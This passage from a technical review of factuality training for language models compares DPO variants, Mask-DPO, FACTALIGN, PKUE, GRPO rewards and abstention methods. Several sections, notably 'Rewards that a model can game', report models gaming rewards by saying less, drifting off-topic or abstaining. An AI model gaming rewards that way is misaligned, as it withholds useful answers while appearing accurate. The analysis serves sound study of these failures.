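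The gain is also small enough to be noise, since the test used 100 medical questions and claims within one answer tend to be right or wrong together. DoLa, a method that needs no training and changes only how the model chooses each word, reached 79.3% on biographies and 62.4% on medical questions. Training on medical questions beat DoLa by only 0.3 points on biographies, and training on biographies beat it by only 1.1 points on medical questions.

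*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) found much larger gains across tasks, using supervised fine-tuning instead of preference pairs. Its method has a model write answers, then splits them into claims. A small classifier uses the model's internal signals to remove claims that the model appears to treat as false. Another model combines the remaining claims into new training answers. The table shows results for models trained on biographies and tested on plot summaries and definitions of medical terms.

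| Model and test | Supported claims, untrained | Trained on biographies | Trained on the tested task | Claims per answer, untrained | Claims per answer, trained on biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, plots | 13.6% | 59.7% | 70.9% | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Mistral-7B, medical | 34.6% | 53.6% | 68.8% | 66.4 | 23.9 |
| Llama-2-7B, plots | 47.4% | 53.2% | 59.2% | 21.1 | 12.8 |
| Llama-2-7B, medical | 33.2% | 49.2% | 65.1% | 68.3 | 28.2 |

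Training on biographies improved both Mistral and Llama-2 on plots and medical terms, though less than training on the tested task did. On biographies, it raised Mistral's score by 47.0 points and Llama-2's by 34.3. The transfer ratios are therefore 0.98 on plots and 0.40 on medical terms for Mistral, and 0.17 on plots and 0.47 on medical terms for Llama-2. The same training carried over better to plots in Mistral but to medical terms in Llama-2, so neither task is consistently closer to biographies.

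Much of the medical gain came with shorter answers. Multiplying the averages gives an estimate that Mistral's supported claims fell from about 23 per answer to 13, while its unsupported claims fell from about 43 to 11. Users who want few errors would welcome this change, but it might not suit someone who wants a full account of a disease.

Shorter answers alone can raise such a score. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* measured this effect by training models on randomly chosen claims, with as many claims per answer as in the full method. On biographies, this raised Mistral's score from 29.6% to 53.4%, about half the gain of the full method. The paper did not repeat this control across tasks, so part of the 19-point medical gain could come from length alone. This concern does not apply to Mistral's plot summaries, which contained ten claims both before and after training.

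The classifier's advantage mostly disappeared when the task changed. On Mistral's biographies, filtering by the model's internal signals beat filtering by Wikipedia by 7.1 points. For the same biography-trained models, the lead was only 0.9 points on plots and 0.7 points on medical terms.

### Four tests of the same training

Plot summaries and medical definitions, like biographies, are paragraphs of facts about a named thing. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025; preprint 2024), in *Beyond Under-Alignment*, included some tasks less like the training task. They trained LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,700 pairs of biographies, then tested them on new biographies, open-ended explanations from FAVA, questions with a false premise, and short questions about particular entities. A false-premise question might be "Why did Marie Curie turn down her second Nobel Prize?" She accepted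 it, so a good answer has to correct the question.

The table shows the results for DPO. The scores for biographies and explanations are FActScores, and the other two are accuracy.

| Test | LLaMA-2, untrained | LLaMA-2, DPO | LLaMA-3, untrained | LLaMA-3, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 82.11 | 87.35 | 86.37 | 91.94 |
| Explanations | 60.37 | 62.37 | 69.14 | 72.32 |
| False premises | 22.99 | 36.18 | 82.91 | 56.01 |
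| Entity questions | 68.09 | 65.11 | 74.29 | 70.21 |
| Average | 58.39 | 62.75 | 78.18 | 72.62 |

On explanations, the transfer ratio is 0.38 for LLaMA-2 and 0.57 for LLaMA-3. After training, LLaMA-3's explanations averaged 29.2 correct facts, up from 27.0, and 10.8 errors, down from 12.0, so the gain here did not come from writing less.

On short entity questions, however, both models lost 3 to 4 points. On questions with false premises, LLaMA-2 gained 13 points from a very low start, while LLaMA-3 lost 27. LLaMA-3 may have lost points because the training pairs contain only requests that deserve a direct answer. Training a model to prefer the biography with more correct facts teaches it to supply facts about a person, and may make it less likely to object to a false premise. LLaMA-2 rarely objected successfully before this training, so its score had little room to fall. Yuan and colleagues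 did not test this explanation.

### Five algorithms and one misleading average

Yuan and colleagues repeated the experiment with four relatives of DPO. Three of the five methods depend on the same quantity, which measures how far training has moved the model towards the better answer and away from the worse one:

$$h = \log r_w - \log r_l$$

Here r_w and r_l are the factors by which training has changed the probabilities of the better and the worse answer.

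DPO minimises −log σ(βh), which keeps falling as h grows. IPO minimises (h − 1/(2τ))², which is lowest when h equals 1/(2τ) and rises if h goes past it. With τ = 0.1 the target is 5, which multiplies the odds of the better answer over the worse one by about 148. RSO, in the simplified form used here, minimises max(0, 1 − γh), which stays at zero once γh reaches 1. CPO drops the frozen copy of the model and adds the ordinary SFT loss on the better answer. KTO was designed for single answers labelled good or bad, but the researchers used a simplified version that takes pairs.

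On LLaMA-3, all five algorithms lowered the average score over the four tests. The largest reported drop was 8.47 points, for RSO, but the average alone doesn't show how much the changes varied by test. RSO raised scores by 3.5 points on biographies and 1.8 on explanations, and lowered them by 3.5 on entity questions. On false premises, the score fell by 35.7 points, from 82.91 to 47.26, which means the model failed more than half of the questions.

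IPO was the only algorithm that did not lower LLaMA-3's accuracy on false premises. It raised that accuracy by 2.9 points, but lowered the biography score by 3.6 points and the entity-question score by 18.1. On LLaMA-2, all five algorithms raised the average score, mainly because false-premise accuracy rose by 11 to 21 points, but all five lowered the score on entity questions.

### Did training change too little, or too much?

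Yuan and colleagues considered two explanations for weak results outside biographies. One is over-alignment, in which training changes the model so much that it wrongly applies habits learned from biographies to other answers. The other is under-alignment, in which training barely changes how the model answers other prompts.

To tell these apart, they measured the token distribution shift, which is how much training changes the probability of each possible next word or word piece, and plotted it by position in the sentence. For example, a rise from 0.5 to 0.8 in the probability of "Warsaw" after "Marie Curie was born in" would be a large shift. If the probabilities in an explanation of how vaccines work barely move, training has hardly changed that kind of answer. The researchers concluded from this comparison that the main problem is under-alignment, and the abstract of the published version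 repeats that conclusion.

The diagnosis fits the results on explanations well. DPO improved LLaMA-2 by 5.2 points on biographies and only 2.0 on explanations, with no sign of harm, as one would expect if the same useful change happened more weakly. However, we can't tell from the size of a shift whether it moves the model towards true statements or only towards another style. Tian and colleagues found that factuality training changes style too. GPT-4 judged their model's text less conversational than the SFT version's in 78% of Llama-1 comparisons.

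The diagnosis is much weaker for the worst result. The main analysis compares biographies with explanations, and the appendix repeats it for the other four algorithms, but both use only LLaMA-2. The largest loss was on false premises, on LLaMA-3. LLaMA-2 improved on that test, so its token shifts can't explain why LLaMA-3 got worse. LLaMA-3's 27-point loss shows a large change in behaviour, which looks more like over-alignment.

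Another experiment in the same paper also counts against under-alignment as a general diagnosis. When Yuan and colleagues trained LLaMA-2 on growing numbers of biography pairs, scores on biographies and explanations soon stopped rising, and accuracy on entity questions fell sharply. More pairs should have helped if the problem were that training had changed too little. Pairs with a larger difference in FActScore did not reliably help either. With DPO, pairs that differed by 0.1 to 0.2 gave better results outside biographies than pairs that differed by more.

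A more direct test would be to measure the token shift in LLaMA-3's answers to false-premise questions. Another would be to raise β in DPO, which keeps the model closer to its starting point. If performance on false-premise questions then fell less, over-alignment would be the better explanation for the drop.

### Pairs built from single facts

The remedy that Yuan and colleagues propose, called APEFT, adds preference pairs about one fact at a time. They take single facts from the biography pairs and keep those that the model "potentially" knows, meaning that its sampled answers contradict one another. Each becomes a short preference pair. A pair of whole biographies mixes many true and false claims, so it gives only a blurred signal about each, whereas a single-fact pair leaves no doubt about which claim the model should prefer. (*Mask-DPO*, which comes up again with the methods for wider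 transfer, works at the level of sentences.)

The table shows the change from the untrained model in points, averaged over the five algorithms.

| Test | LLaMA-2, biography pairs | LLaMA-2, with single-fact pairs | LLaMA-3, biography pairs | LLaMA-3, with single-fact pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | +4.4 | +5.8 | +2.0 | +1.4 |
| Explanations | +2.1 | +4.5 | +1.3 | −1.4 |
| False premises | +14.5 | +12.9 | −19.9 | +1.8 |
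| Entity questions | −3.4 | +0.1 | −6.6 | +2.3 |
| Average | +4.4 | +5.8 | −5.8 | +1.0 |

The preprint reports an average improvement of 3.45%. This is close to the gain over the untrained models, which averages 3.42 points across both models and all five algorithms. The gain was 5.8 points on LLaMA-2 but only 1.0 on LLaMA-3, where single-fact pairs mostly made up for accuracy lost with the biography pairs.

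The repair was incomplete with two of the algorithms, DPO and RSO. Under DPO, LLaMA-3's accuracy on false premises recovered from 56.01 to 67.30, still 15.6 points below the untrained model. Under RSO, it recovered to 71.20, 11.7 points below. The average scores, 76.19 under DPO and 77.23 under RSO, also stayed below the untrained model's 78.18.

The other three algorithms raised false-premise accuracy above the untrained level, to between 92% and 97%. These high scores call for caution, because the test set contains only false premises and a model that objected to every question would also do well. The two best algorithms, IPO and KTO, lowered the explanation score by about 4 points. Adding single-fact pairs lowered LLaMA-3's explanation score under all five algorithms, compared with biography pairs alone. If weak transfer to explanations was the original problem, the added pairs made it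 worse on this newer model.

The repair depends on more than short questions. As a control, the researchers replaced the single-fact pairs with pairs made from TriviaQA questions about famous people in the training data. These raised LLaMA-3's average accuracy on entity questions to 80.2%, higher than the 76.6% with single-fact pairs, but its false-premise accuracy fell to 54.8%, below even the 63.0% with biography pairs alone. So the source of the facts or the way the pairs present them must matter, though the experiment does not separate the two.

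A few of the printed results also look like copying errors. One control run has the same biography score and the same two fact counts on LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3, and two LLaMA-3 runs have the same three figures for explanations. One of those two runs is RSO with single-fact pairs, so its explanation score of 69.40 may be wrong. The large changes on false premises don't depend on any of these figures.

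## What makes the gains of training carry further?

Training on biographies improved other long answers less than it improved biographies, and it often made short answers worse. Researchers have since tried to extend the gains to other answers by changing the feedback, the range of topics, the training task or the reward. Most tested their models on new topics, but only a few tested them on new tasks.

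### Feedback on single sentences

Yuan and colleagues added pairs about single facts because whole biographies mix true and false claims. *Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) kept the long answers and changed the loss. Gu, Zhang and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each question and had a separate model, ANAH-v2, label every sentence as right or wrong. They used the answer with the largest share of right sentences as the preferred one and the answer with the smallest share as the rejected one.

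Suppose the preferred answer reads "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. She won two Nobel Prizes. She studied at Oxford." The rejected answer reads "Marie Curie was born in Kraków. She won two Nobel Prizes. She discovered oxygen." Ordinary DPO compares whole answers, so it pushes up the false sentence about Oxford and pushes down the true sentence about the Nobel Prizes in the rejected answer. Mask-DPO leaves both of those sentences out of the loss:

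$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{right}(y_w)}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_i\mid x,s_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_i\mid x,s_{<i})}\;-\;\beta\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{wrong}(y_l)}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_j\mid x,s_{<j})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_j\mid x,s_{<j})}\right)$$

The first sum covers only the correct sentences of the preferred answer y_w, and the second covers only the incorrect sentences of the rejected answer y_l. The symbol s_{<i} stands for the sentences before sentence i, so a masked sentence still serves as context for later ones. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the Oxford sentence while changing nothing else, the ordinary DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.66, while the masked loss stays the same.

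Gu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 8,046 questions about 2,682 topics. One question asks what a hei-tiki (a Māori pendant) is. They tested the model on 177 questions about other topics and on 183 biographies.

| Model | Own test set, ANAH-v2 | Own test set, FActScore | Biographies, FActScore | Correct / incorrect facts per biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 49.19 | 19.43 | 30.29 | 16.83 / 31.57 |
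| Tian and colleagues' method | 56.83 | 22.67 | 37.97 | 15.93 / 23.97 |
| DPO without the mask | 68.44 | 23.43 | – | – |
| Mask-DPO | 77.53 | 25.56 | 39.39 | 12.16 / 15.24 |

The abstract reports a rise from 49.19 to 77.53 in-domain and from 30.29 to 39.39 on biographies, but on different metrics. The in-domain figures come from ANAH-v2, which measures the share of sentences without a hallucination, and the biography figures come from FActScore, which scores individual facts. Dividing the biography gain by the in-domain gain gives a transfer ratio of 0.32, but using FActScore for both gives 1.48. ANAH-v2 was also used to choose the training pairs, so it probably overstates the in-domain gain.

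The gain on biographies came with a loss of detail. On Gu and colleagues' own test set, the trained model kept nearly all its correct facts by FActScore's count (5.90 per answer, down from 5.95). In biographies, it gave 28% fewer correct facts and half as many false ones. It is unclear how much the mask contributed to the gain on biographies, because Gu and colleagues compared DPO with and without it only on their own test set. Tian and colleagues' method came within 1.4 points of the trained model on biographies and kept more correct facts.

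### More topics or more questions

Gu and colleagues also varied the training data. With the same number of questions, covering more topics worked better.

| Training questions | Fewer topics, three questions each | All 2,682 topics, fewer questions each |
|---|---|---|
| 2,682 | 65.04 (894 topics) | 69.03 |
| 5,364 | 71.56 (1,788 topics) | 73.03 |
| 8,046 | 77.53 (2,682 topics) | 77.53 |

The researchers point out that the score rises faster when they add topics than when they add questions. This is weak evidence, because both columns end at the same model, so the column that starts lower has to rise faster. The gaps within each row, 4.0 and 1.5 points, are better evidence, but they are based on ANAH-v2 scores on the researchers' own test set, so they concern new topics and not new tasks.

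Gu and colleagues suggest an explanation for this result: a model's knowledge forms a network in which similar topics lie close together, and a hallucination occurs when an answer about one topic includes facts that belong to a neighbouring one. Training the model to separate a topic from its neighbours then also helps with questions about those neighbours. If this is right, training on a wide range of topics helps because fewer new questions are far from every topic in the training set.

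To test this, they split the training topics into a half closer to the test topics and a half farther away. When they measured distance with Llama's own internal vectors, training on the near half gave 73.4% and training on the far half gave 68.9%. With vectors from two other models, the difference was below 1 point, similar to the difference between two random halves. InternLM2-7B showed the same pattern, with a smaller gap of 2.4 points when they used its own vectors. The gains therefore seem to shrink as the test topics get farther from the training topics, as the harm from unfamiliar facts did, and which topics are close appears to depend on the model.

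Another experiment is harder to interpret. Gu and colleagues sampled up to 256 answers per question and kept the best. With 256 samples, training raised the best answer's score from 81.0% to 94.1%, which they take as proof that training changed the model's knowledge and not only how often it gives good answers. But ANAH-v2 both picked and scored these answers, and a model could also score higher by writing fewer risky sentences. The trained model's lead also shrank from 23 points with one sample to 13 with 256, though scores near 100% leave less room for a lead.

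### Whole subject areas left out of training

In Mask-DPO's data, a topic is usually a single thing, such as a pendant. *FACTALIGN* (Huang and Chen, 2024) uses 38 broad subject areas, so leaving some out of training is a harder test. Its method also gives feedback on sentences, but it builds on the original form of KTO, so it needs no preference pairs. It counts a sentence as good if a reference source supports every claim in it, and a whole answer as good if its F1 score exceeds 0.75.

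F1 combines precision with coverage, which is the number of supported claims divided by 100 and capped at 1. (The printed formula counts all claims, but the reported scores fit better if only supported claims are counted.) An answer with 40 supported claims out of 50 has a precision of 0.8, a coverage of 0.4 and an F1 of 0.53. A model can therefore raise its F1 by making fewer errors or by writing more.

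Huang and Chen trained the small model Gemma-2B on 19 of the 38 areas and tested it on all of them. The table gives F1 in percent.

| Training | 19 areas used in training | 19 areas left out |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 61.97 | 61.36 |
| General preference data, no factuality data | 69.45 | 68.23 |
| Factuality data from 19 areas added | 76.49 | 72.23 |

The transfer ratio, which is the gain in the areas left out of the factuality data divided by the gain in the areas it covered, is 0.75 when measured against SFT. But more than half of the gain in the areas left out comes from general preference data. Compared with the model trained on general preference data alone, the factuality data added 7.0 points in the areas it covered and 4.0 in the others, a ratio of 0.57.

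Much of the gain that carried over may have come from longer answers. When Huang and Chen trained Gemma on all 38 areas, it wrote 135 claims per answer instead of 67, while precision rose only from 77.4% to 79.6%. By these averages, its unsupported claims also rose, from about 15 per answer to 28. Huang and Chen compare seen and unseen areas only by F1, which doesn't separate accuracy from length.

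The results for LLaMA-3-8B are more encouraging. Its precision rose by 6.6 points on the 38 areas, and its FActScore on biographies rose by 7.9 points, with about 10% more claims per biography. The averages imply that each biography had about seven more supported facts and about two fewer unsupported ones, whereas Mask-DPO improved its score by leaving facts out. Here too, the researchers tested the sentence-level feedback separately only on questions like those in training.

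### Training on short, precise questions

*Exploring the Generalizability of Factual Hallucination Mitigation via Enhancing Precise Knowledge Utilization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that biographies give an unclear training signal because many different answers are acceptable and software often misjudges individual claims. Its method, PKUE, instead trains on short questions with one right answer, such as "In which year was the first microwave quantum amplifier made?"

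FactualBench is a set of 181,176 Chinese questions in 21 domains, built from the online encyclopedia Baidu Baike. It draws only on entries with at least half a million views, to favour facts that models have probably seen. GPT-4 wrote and filtered the questions, and about 86% of a sample of 1,000 were of high quality. The main experiment used 24,000 training questions. The model answered each question eight times at a high temperature, and a checker compared its responses with the correct answer. DPO then trained the model on up to eight pairs of right and wrong answers per question.

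A question produces a pair only if the model gets it right at least once and wrong at least once. PKUE therefore skips facts the model never recalls, which Gekhman and colleagues found harmful to train on, and facts it always recalls, from which it has little left to learn. It trains on facts the model recalls unreliably, the kind that also gave Gekhman and colleagues their best results.

The table shows each change from the untrained model, in points. The comparison method, from Tian and colleagues, trains on open-ended requests such as biographies.

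| Test | Qwen2-7B, PKUE | Qwen2-7B, Tian and colleagues | Baichuan1, PKUE | Baichuan1, Tian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactualBench (short questions) | +2.5 | 0.0 | +9.1 | +2.2 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions, in English) | +1.7 | +1.7 | +3.6 | +1.7 |
| HalluQA (misleading questions) | +3.3 | +4.0 | +6.4 | −1.1 |
| CMMLU (multiple-choice exam) | +1.3 | −0.7 | +1.3 | +0.1 |
| HaluEval (spotting hallucinations, in English) | +1.7 | −1.5 | +0.3 | +0.6 |
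| AlignBench (general abilities, out of 100) | +2.7 | −2.0 | +2.7 | −7.4 |

PKUE improved every score, even when the question format or language changed. Averaged over the four other factual tests, the transfer ratio was 0.79 for Qwen2 and 0.32 for Baichuan1. Some of the gains were small. Qwen2's gain on TruthfulQA was about 14 of 817 questions, and Tian and colleagues' method did just as well there. On HaluEval, Baichuan1 stayed close to the 50% that guessing would give.

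PKUE had a clearer effect on other abilities, raising both models' scores on all eight parts of AlignBench, including mathematics, writing and role play. A judge also preferred the trained model's answers to the original's in 58% of comparisons for Qwen2 and 55% for Baichuan1. Using the full training set, which is more than seven times as large, increased Baichuan1's average gain from 3.9 to 5.0 points.

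Zhang and colleagues did not check the facts in long answers, so it is unclear whether PKUE improves biographies. They also counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer, so PKUE trains a model to recall what it knows but does not teach it when to abstain.

### Why both answers should come from the same model

The source of the training answers mattered more than their quality. Zhang and colleagues trained Baichuan1 with DPO, using GPT-4's correct answers as the preferred ones and Baichuan1's own wrong answers as the rejected ones. Accuracy on FactualBench fell from 48.2% to 5.4%. Accuracy was 49.1% when GPT-4 wrote both the right and the wrong answers, and 58.3% when Baichuan1 wrote both.

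When the preferred and rejected answers come from different sources, they also differ in style, and a model can lower the DPO loss by changing its style instead of recalling facts better. Gu and colleagues ran into this problem when they gave Llama a reference document for writing the preferred answers but not the rejected ones. Its score fell from 49.2% to 39.4%, below the untrained model. Lin and colleagues' retrieval-backed pairs had failed in the same way.

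The answers used for training can also go out of date as the model improves. Huang and Chen therefore sampled new answers from the improved model in three rounds. Gemma's F1 was 86.5% with three rounds and 77.1% with only one. Reinforcement learning goes further by scoring new answers throughout training.

### Rewards that a model can game

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov et al., 2025) used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason before writing a long answer. Training a model to reason about other subjects doesn't seem to make its long answers more factual. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which learned to reason mainly on mathematics and code, scored 10 and 13 points lower on precision in long answers than related models without that training.

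A reward for precision alone invites a model to say less, and adding a reward for detail invites it to change the subject. In an early experiment, a model asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" replied that he was an immigration attorney, then recited correct facts about immigration law. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues therefore defined a reward with three parts:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda\log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{better than the original model's answer}]$$

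F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. The first part is precision, with a small correction so that an answer with one claim, which is true, scores 0.5 and an answer with 20 claims, all true, scores 0.95. The second part rewards detail. The third part is a language model's comparison of the answer with one from the original model.

The table averages results over six sets of requests for long answers. The win rate is how often GPT-4o chose the trained model's answer over the original model's.

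| Training | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| SFT, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| GRPO, precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| GRPO, precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| GRPO, precision and comparison | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| GRPO, all three parts | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |

The model trained for precision and detail had the best factual scores but the lowest win rate. Counting correct facts as well as precision discourages short answers, but not irrelevant ones. The comparison with the original model fixed this but lowered precision by 1.6 points. The main results come from the version with λ = 0, which has no separate reward for detail. Its answers were still more detailed than the original model's, perhaps because the correction in the first part already favours longer answers.

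These gains carried over well to new sources of questions. Llama 4 wrote the training requests in the style of two existing sets, including LongFact, which was also one of the six tests. Precision rose by 19.4 points on LongFact and by 19.5 to 32.6 on the other five, including 21.2 on biographies. All six tests ask for long answers, so the study gives no evidence about questions with short answers. A faster version of VeriScore, the fact-checking program used for the final scores, also supplied the training reward, and nobody checked the answers by hand.

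### An all-or-nothing reward

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses an all-or-nothing reward, which is 1 if a checker finds no contradiction between the answer and a set of retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. If an answer contains nine true claims and one false one, adding ten safe, true claims would raise a reward based on the share of true claims from 0.90 to 0.95. The all-or-nothing reward would stay at 0 until the model corrected or dropped the false claim.

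Qwen3-8B was trained with GRPO on real requests from WildChat, a collection of conversations with OpenAI's models, and several kinds of training were compared on the same prompts. The first four columns of results give the percentage of false claims in long answers or of wrong short answers, so lower is better. WildHallucinations asks for long answers, and GPQA is a difficult multiple-choice science test. AlpacaEval measures how well answers do against a reference model's, and the last column is the average of ten tests of general ability.

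| Training | Biographies | WildHallucinations | PopQA | GPQA | AlpacaEval | Ten skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 47.6 | 71.2 | 50.0 | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| DPO | 66.9 | 39.8 | 65.2 | 49.1 | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| GRPO, share of supported claims | 51.7 | 29.5 | 43.6 | 41.1 | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| GRPO, all or nothing | 45.8 | 29.2 | 26.8 | 28.3 | 53.9 | 62.2 |

The two rewards perform fairly similarly on long answers. The all-or-nothing reward does much better on short questions, largely because "I don't know" contradicts nothing and so earns the full reward. The model trained with it abstained on 55% of PopQA questions, yet its correct answers fell only from about 20 to 18 per 100 questions. When the researchers asked for a best guess on every question, its accuracy was slightly higher than before training, so it had not forgotten the answers.

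The reward also strongly encourages the model to say less. In the earlier example of claims that are each 95% likely to be true, cutting an answer from 20 claims to five raises its chance of earning the reward from 36% to 77%. Only the penalty for drifting from the original model counteracts this. In one experiment with a weak penalty, the model wrote very short, uninformative answers, and tripling the penalty prevented this. The main Qwen3-8B run used the weaker penalty without this problem, so the right strength seems to depend on the model.

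In that run, biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6, so almost everything the model dropped was false. This is a much better tradeoff than Mask-DPO's, though the model and claim counter were different. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses the problem more directly by adding a reward for covering a checklist of facts that the model knows. The paper gives one example of an answer that became both longer and more accurate, but a single example can't show how often this happens.

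The claim that skills were preserved needs some qualification. Chen, Asai and colleagues stopped training if any of the ten skill scores fell by more than 10%, so they partly selected for the result. The model trained on the share of supported claims lost 23% on AlpacaEval, which suggests that the rule did not limit both runs equally. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, the all-or-nothing reward lowered the average skill score slightly, from 58.7 to 58.2. Still, the contrast on AlpacaEval is large and fits Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' finding that a reward for supported claims alone makes answers less useful. Mask-DPO raised the score on one mathematics test by 1.3 points, lowered it on a harder test by 5.0 and slightly reduced both coding scores.

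### New topics or new tasks

For each change, the table lists the furthest factual test and whether the researchers made a comparison there that shows the change's effect.

| Change | Furthest test | Comparison at that distance |
|---|---|---|
| Masking sentences | Biographies | None; DPO without the mask ran only in-domain |
| More topics | New topics, same kind of question | Same number of questions, fewer topics |
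| Factuality data from 19 areas | 19 other areas, same kind of question | General preference data alone |
| Short questions (PKUE) | Multiple choice, misleading questions, English | Methods trained on long answers |
| Reward for beating the original answer | Six sets of long answers | Same reward without that part |
| All-or-nothing reward | Short questions and multiple choice | Other rewards on the same prompts |

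PKUE and the all-or-nothing reward have the best evidence of transfer to new tasks. PKUE's evidence covers more kinds of test, but the methods it was compared with used different training data, so the benefit could come from its questions, the way it builds pairs, or both. The comparison for the all-or-nothing reward is better controlled, but its training requests came from real conversations, which probably included some short questions, and much of its gain on short questions came from abstaining.

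The evidence that sentence-level feedback and topic diversity each bring a separate benefit covers only new topics. Training on more topics is still sensible, since it requires few extra resources and gave better results at both data sizes. None of these studies repeated the false-premise test on which biography training lowered LLaMA-3's score by 27 points. The closest available evidence is PKUE's gains on misleading questions, which come from two models that are strongest in Chinese.

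## Does learning to say "I don't know" carry over to new tasks?

A model that abstains more, like the one trained with the all-or-nothing reward, may have learned to recognise the questions it would get wrong, which is useful on any task, or it may just abstain more often on all questions. Either change reduces hallucinations on a difficult test. To tell them apart, we have to check how often the model abstains on questions it could have answered.

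### Refusals as training targets

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) asked the model each training question once and compared its answer with the correct one. They kept the correct answer as the target if the model was right, and replaced it with one of 16 phrases, such as "It is impossible to know", if it was wrong. They then ran ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on these targets.

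Later comparisons often use this version, but it is a variant in the original paper. The paper's main version keeps the correct answer in every target and adds "I am sure" or "I am unsure". This also trains the model on facts it hasn't already learned, which Gekhman and colleagues found harmful.

The researchers trained the refusal version on 15 subject domains from Pararel and tested it on those and 16 others. The table shows their results for LLaMA-13B, converted to answers per 100 questions. The first two models answer every question.

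| Model | Familiar domains: correct / wrong | Net score | New domains: correct / wrong | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 41.5 / 58.5 | −16.9 | 34.5 / 65.5 | −31.0 |
| Ordinary SFT | 66.5 / 33.5 | 33.1 | 41.8 / 58.2 | −16.4 |
| R-Tuning | 38.3 / 5.7 | 32.6 | 23.0 / 7.2 | 15.8 |

By this score, R-Tuning did no better than ordinary SFT on familiar domains. On new domains it was 32 points ahead, because SFT had trained the other model to answer even when it didn't know the answer. The R-Tuning model was also fairly good at choosing which questions to answer. The untrained model was right on 69% of the questions that the R-Tuning model chose to answer, compared with 34.5% of all questions in the new domains. The smallest model, OpenLLaMA-3B, chose less well and still scored below zero on new domains.

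Zhang, Diao and colleagues call refusal a "meta-skill" that carries over to other tasks. As evidence, they trained a model on five datasets using the main version of their method and tested it on HaluEval, where it ranked its right answers above its wrong ones better than a model trained with ordinary SFT did. But HaluEval's questions come from HotpotQA, one of the five training datasets, so the task was hardly new.

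The refusal version of LLaMA-13B also refused 99% of questions built on false assumptions, such as why mice can catch cats, while the model without this training refused 24% even when told it could refuse. The test sets of unanswerable questions included no answerable ones, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%. The same kind of training made LLaMA-13B refuse 70% of the answerable questions in Pararel's new domains.

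### A reward with three values

Wei and colleagues' TruthRL uses GRPO instead of fixed targets. A correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1.

Suppose GRPO samples two answers to a question, an abstention and an invented date. A two-valued reward, 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, gives both answers −1. The group's mean is also −1, so both advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the pair. A three-valued reward gives the abstention 0 and the invented date −1, so the mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the abstention an advantage of +1 and the invented date an advantage of −1.

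The two-valued reward also causes problems when a group contains a correct answer, because an abstention then gets the same negative advantage as a wrong answer. Under the three-valued reward, an abstention in a group of four gets an advantage of +0.30 if one of the other answers is correct and two are wrong, and −1.73 if all three are correct. TruthRL favours abstention when wrong answers outnumber correct ones in the group, which matches the 50% threshold for answering under this scoring rule. In Wei and colleagues' training runs, the two-valued reward soon drove abstention to nearly zero.

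Changing the reward for abstention moves that threshold. With a reward of −0.5, answering is worthwhile above a 25% chance of being right; with +0.5, the chance must be above 75%. On CRAG with retrieval, Llama-3.1-8B gave 57.7% correct and 26.9% wrong answers with a reward of −0.5, 56.6% and 19.4% with zero, and 50.5% and 15.8% with +0.5. Zero gives the best net truthfulness score, but +0.5 is best if a wrong answer loses 3 points. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that the abstention reward directly controls this tradeoff, and that larger models lost less accuracy at moderate values.

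### Better judgement or more silence

Wei and colleagues trained on CRAG and tested on CRAG, Natural Questions (NQ), HotpotQA, and MuSiQue. The last two have questions that combine several facts. The table gives net truthfulness scores without retrieval and the average shares of correct and wrong answers.

| Model and method | CRAG | NQ | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | Average correct | Average wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
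| Llama-3.1-8B, prompt | −4.4 | −5.2 | −19.9 | −54.2 | 32.1% | 53.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, R-Tuning | −13.7 | −16.6 | −3.5 | −20.7 | 19.9% | 33.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthRL | 22.4 | 12.9 | 14.3 | −7.7 | 31.0% | 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompt | −17.4 | −32.4 | −36.0 | −68.8 | 22.7% | 61.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, R-Tuning | −7.5 | −0.9 | 3.3 | −0.7 | 9.8% | 11.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthRL | 16.2 | −1.6 | 9.8 | −1.7 | 18.6% | 12.9% |
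| Always abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

TruthRL cut Llama's wrong answers by more than half, but Llama also gave about one fewer correct answer per 100 questions. Qwen's wrong answers fell by nearly four-fifths, and it gave about four fewer correct answers per 100.

The last row shows that a model can easily appear to improve just by abstaining more. A model that always abstains would beat every prompted score in the table. Compared with prompting, Llama gained 26.8 points on CRAG and 46.5 on MuSiQue, a transfer ratio of 1.74, but refusing every MuSiQue question would have gained 54.2. TruthRL still scored below zero on MuSiQue with both models, and on NQ with Qwen.

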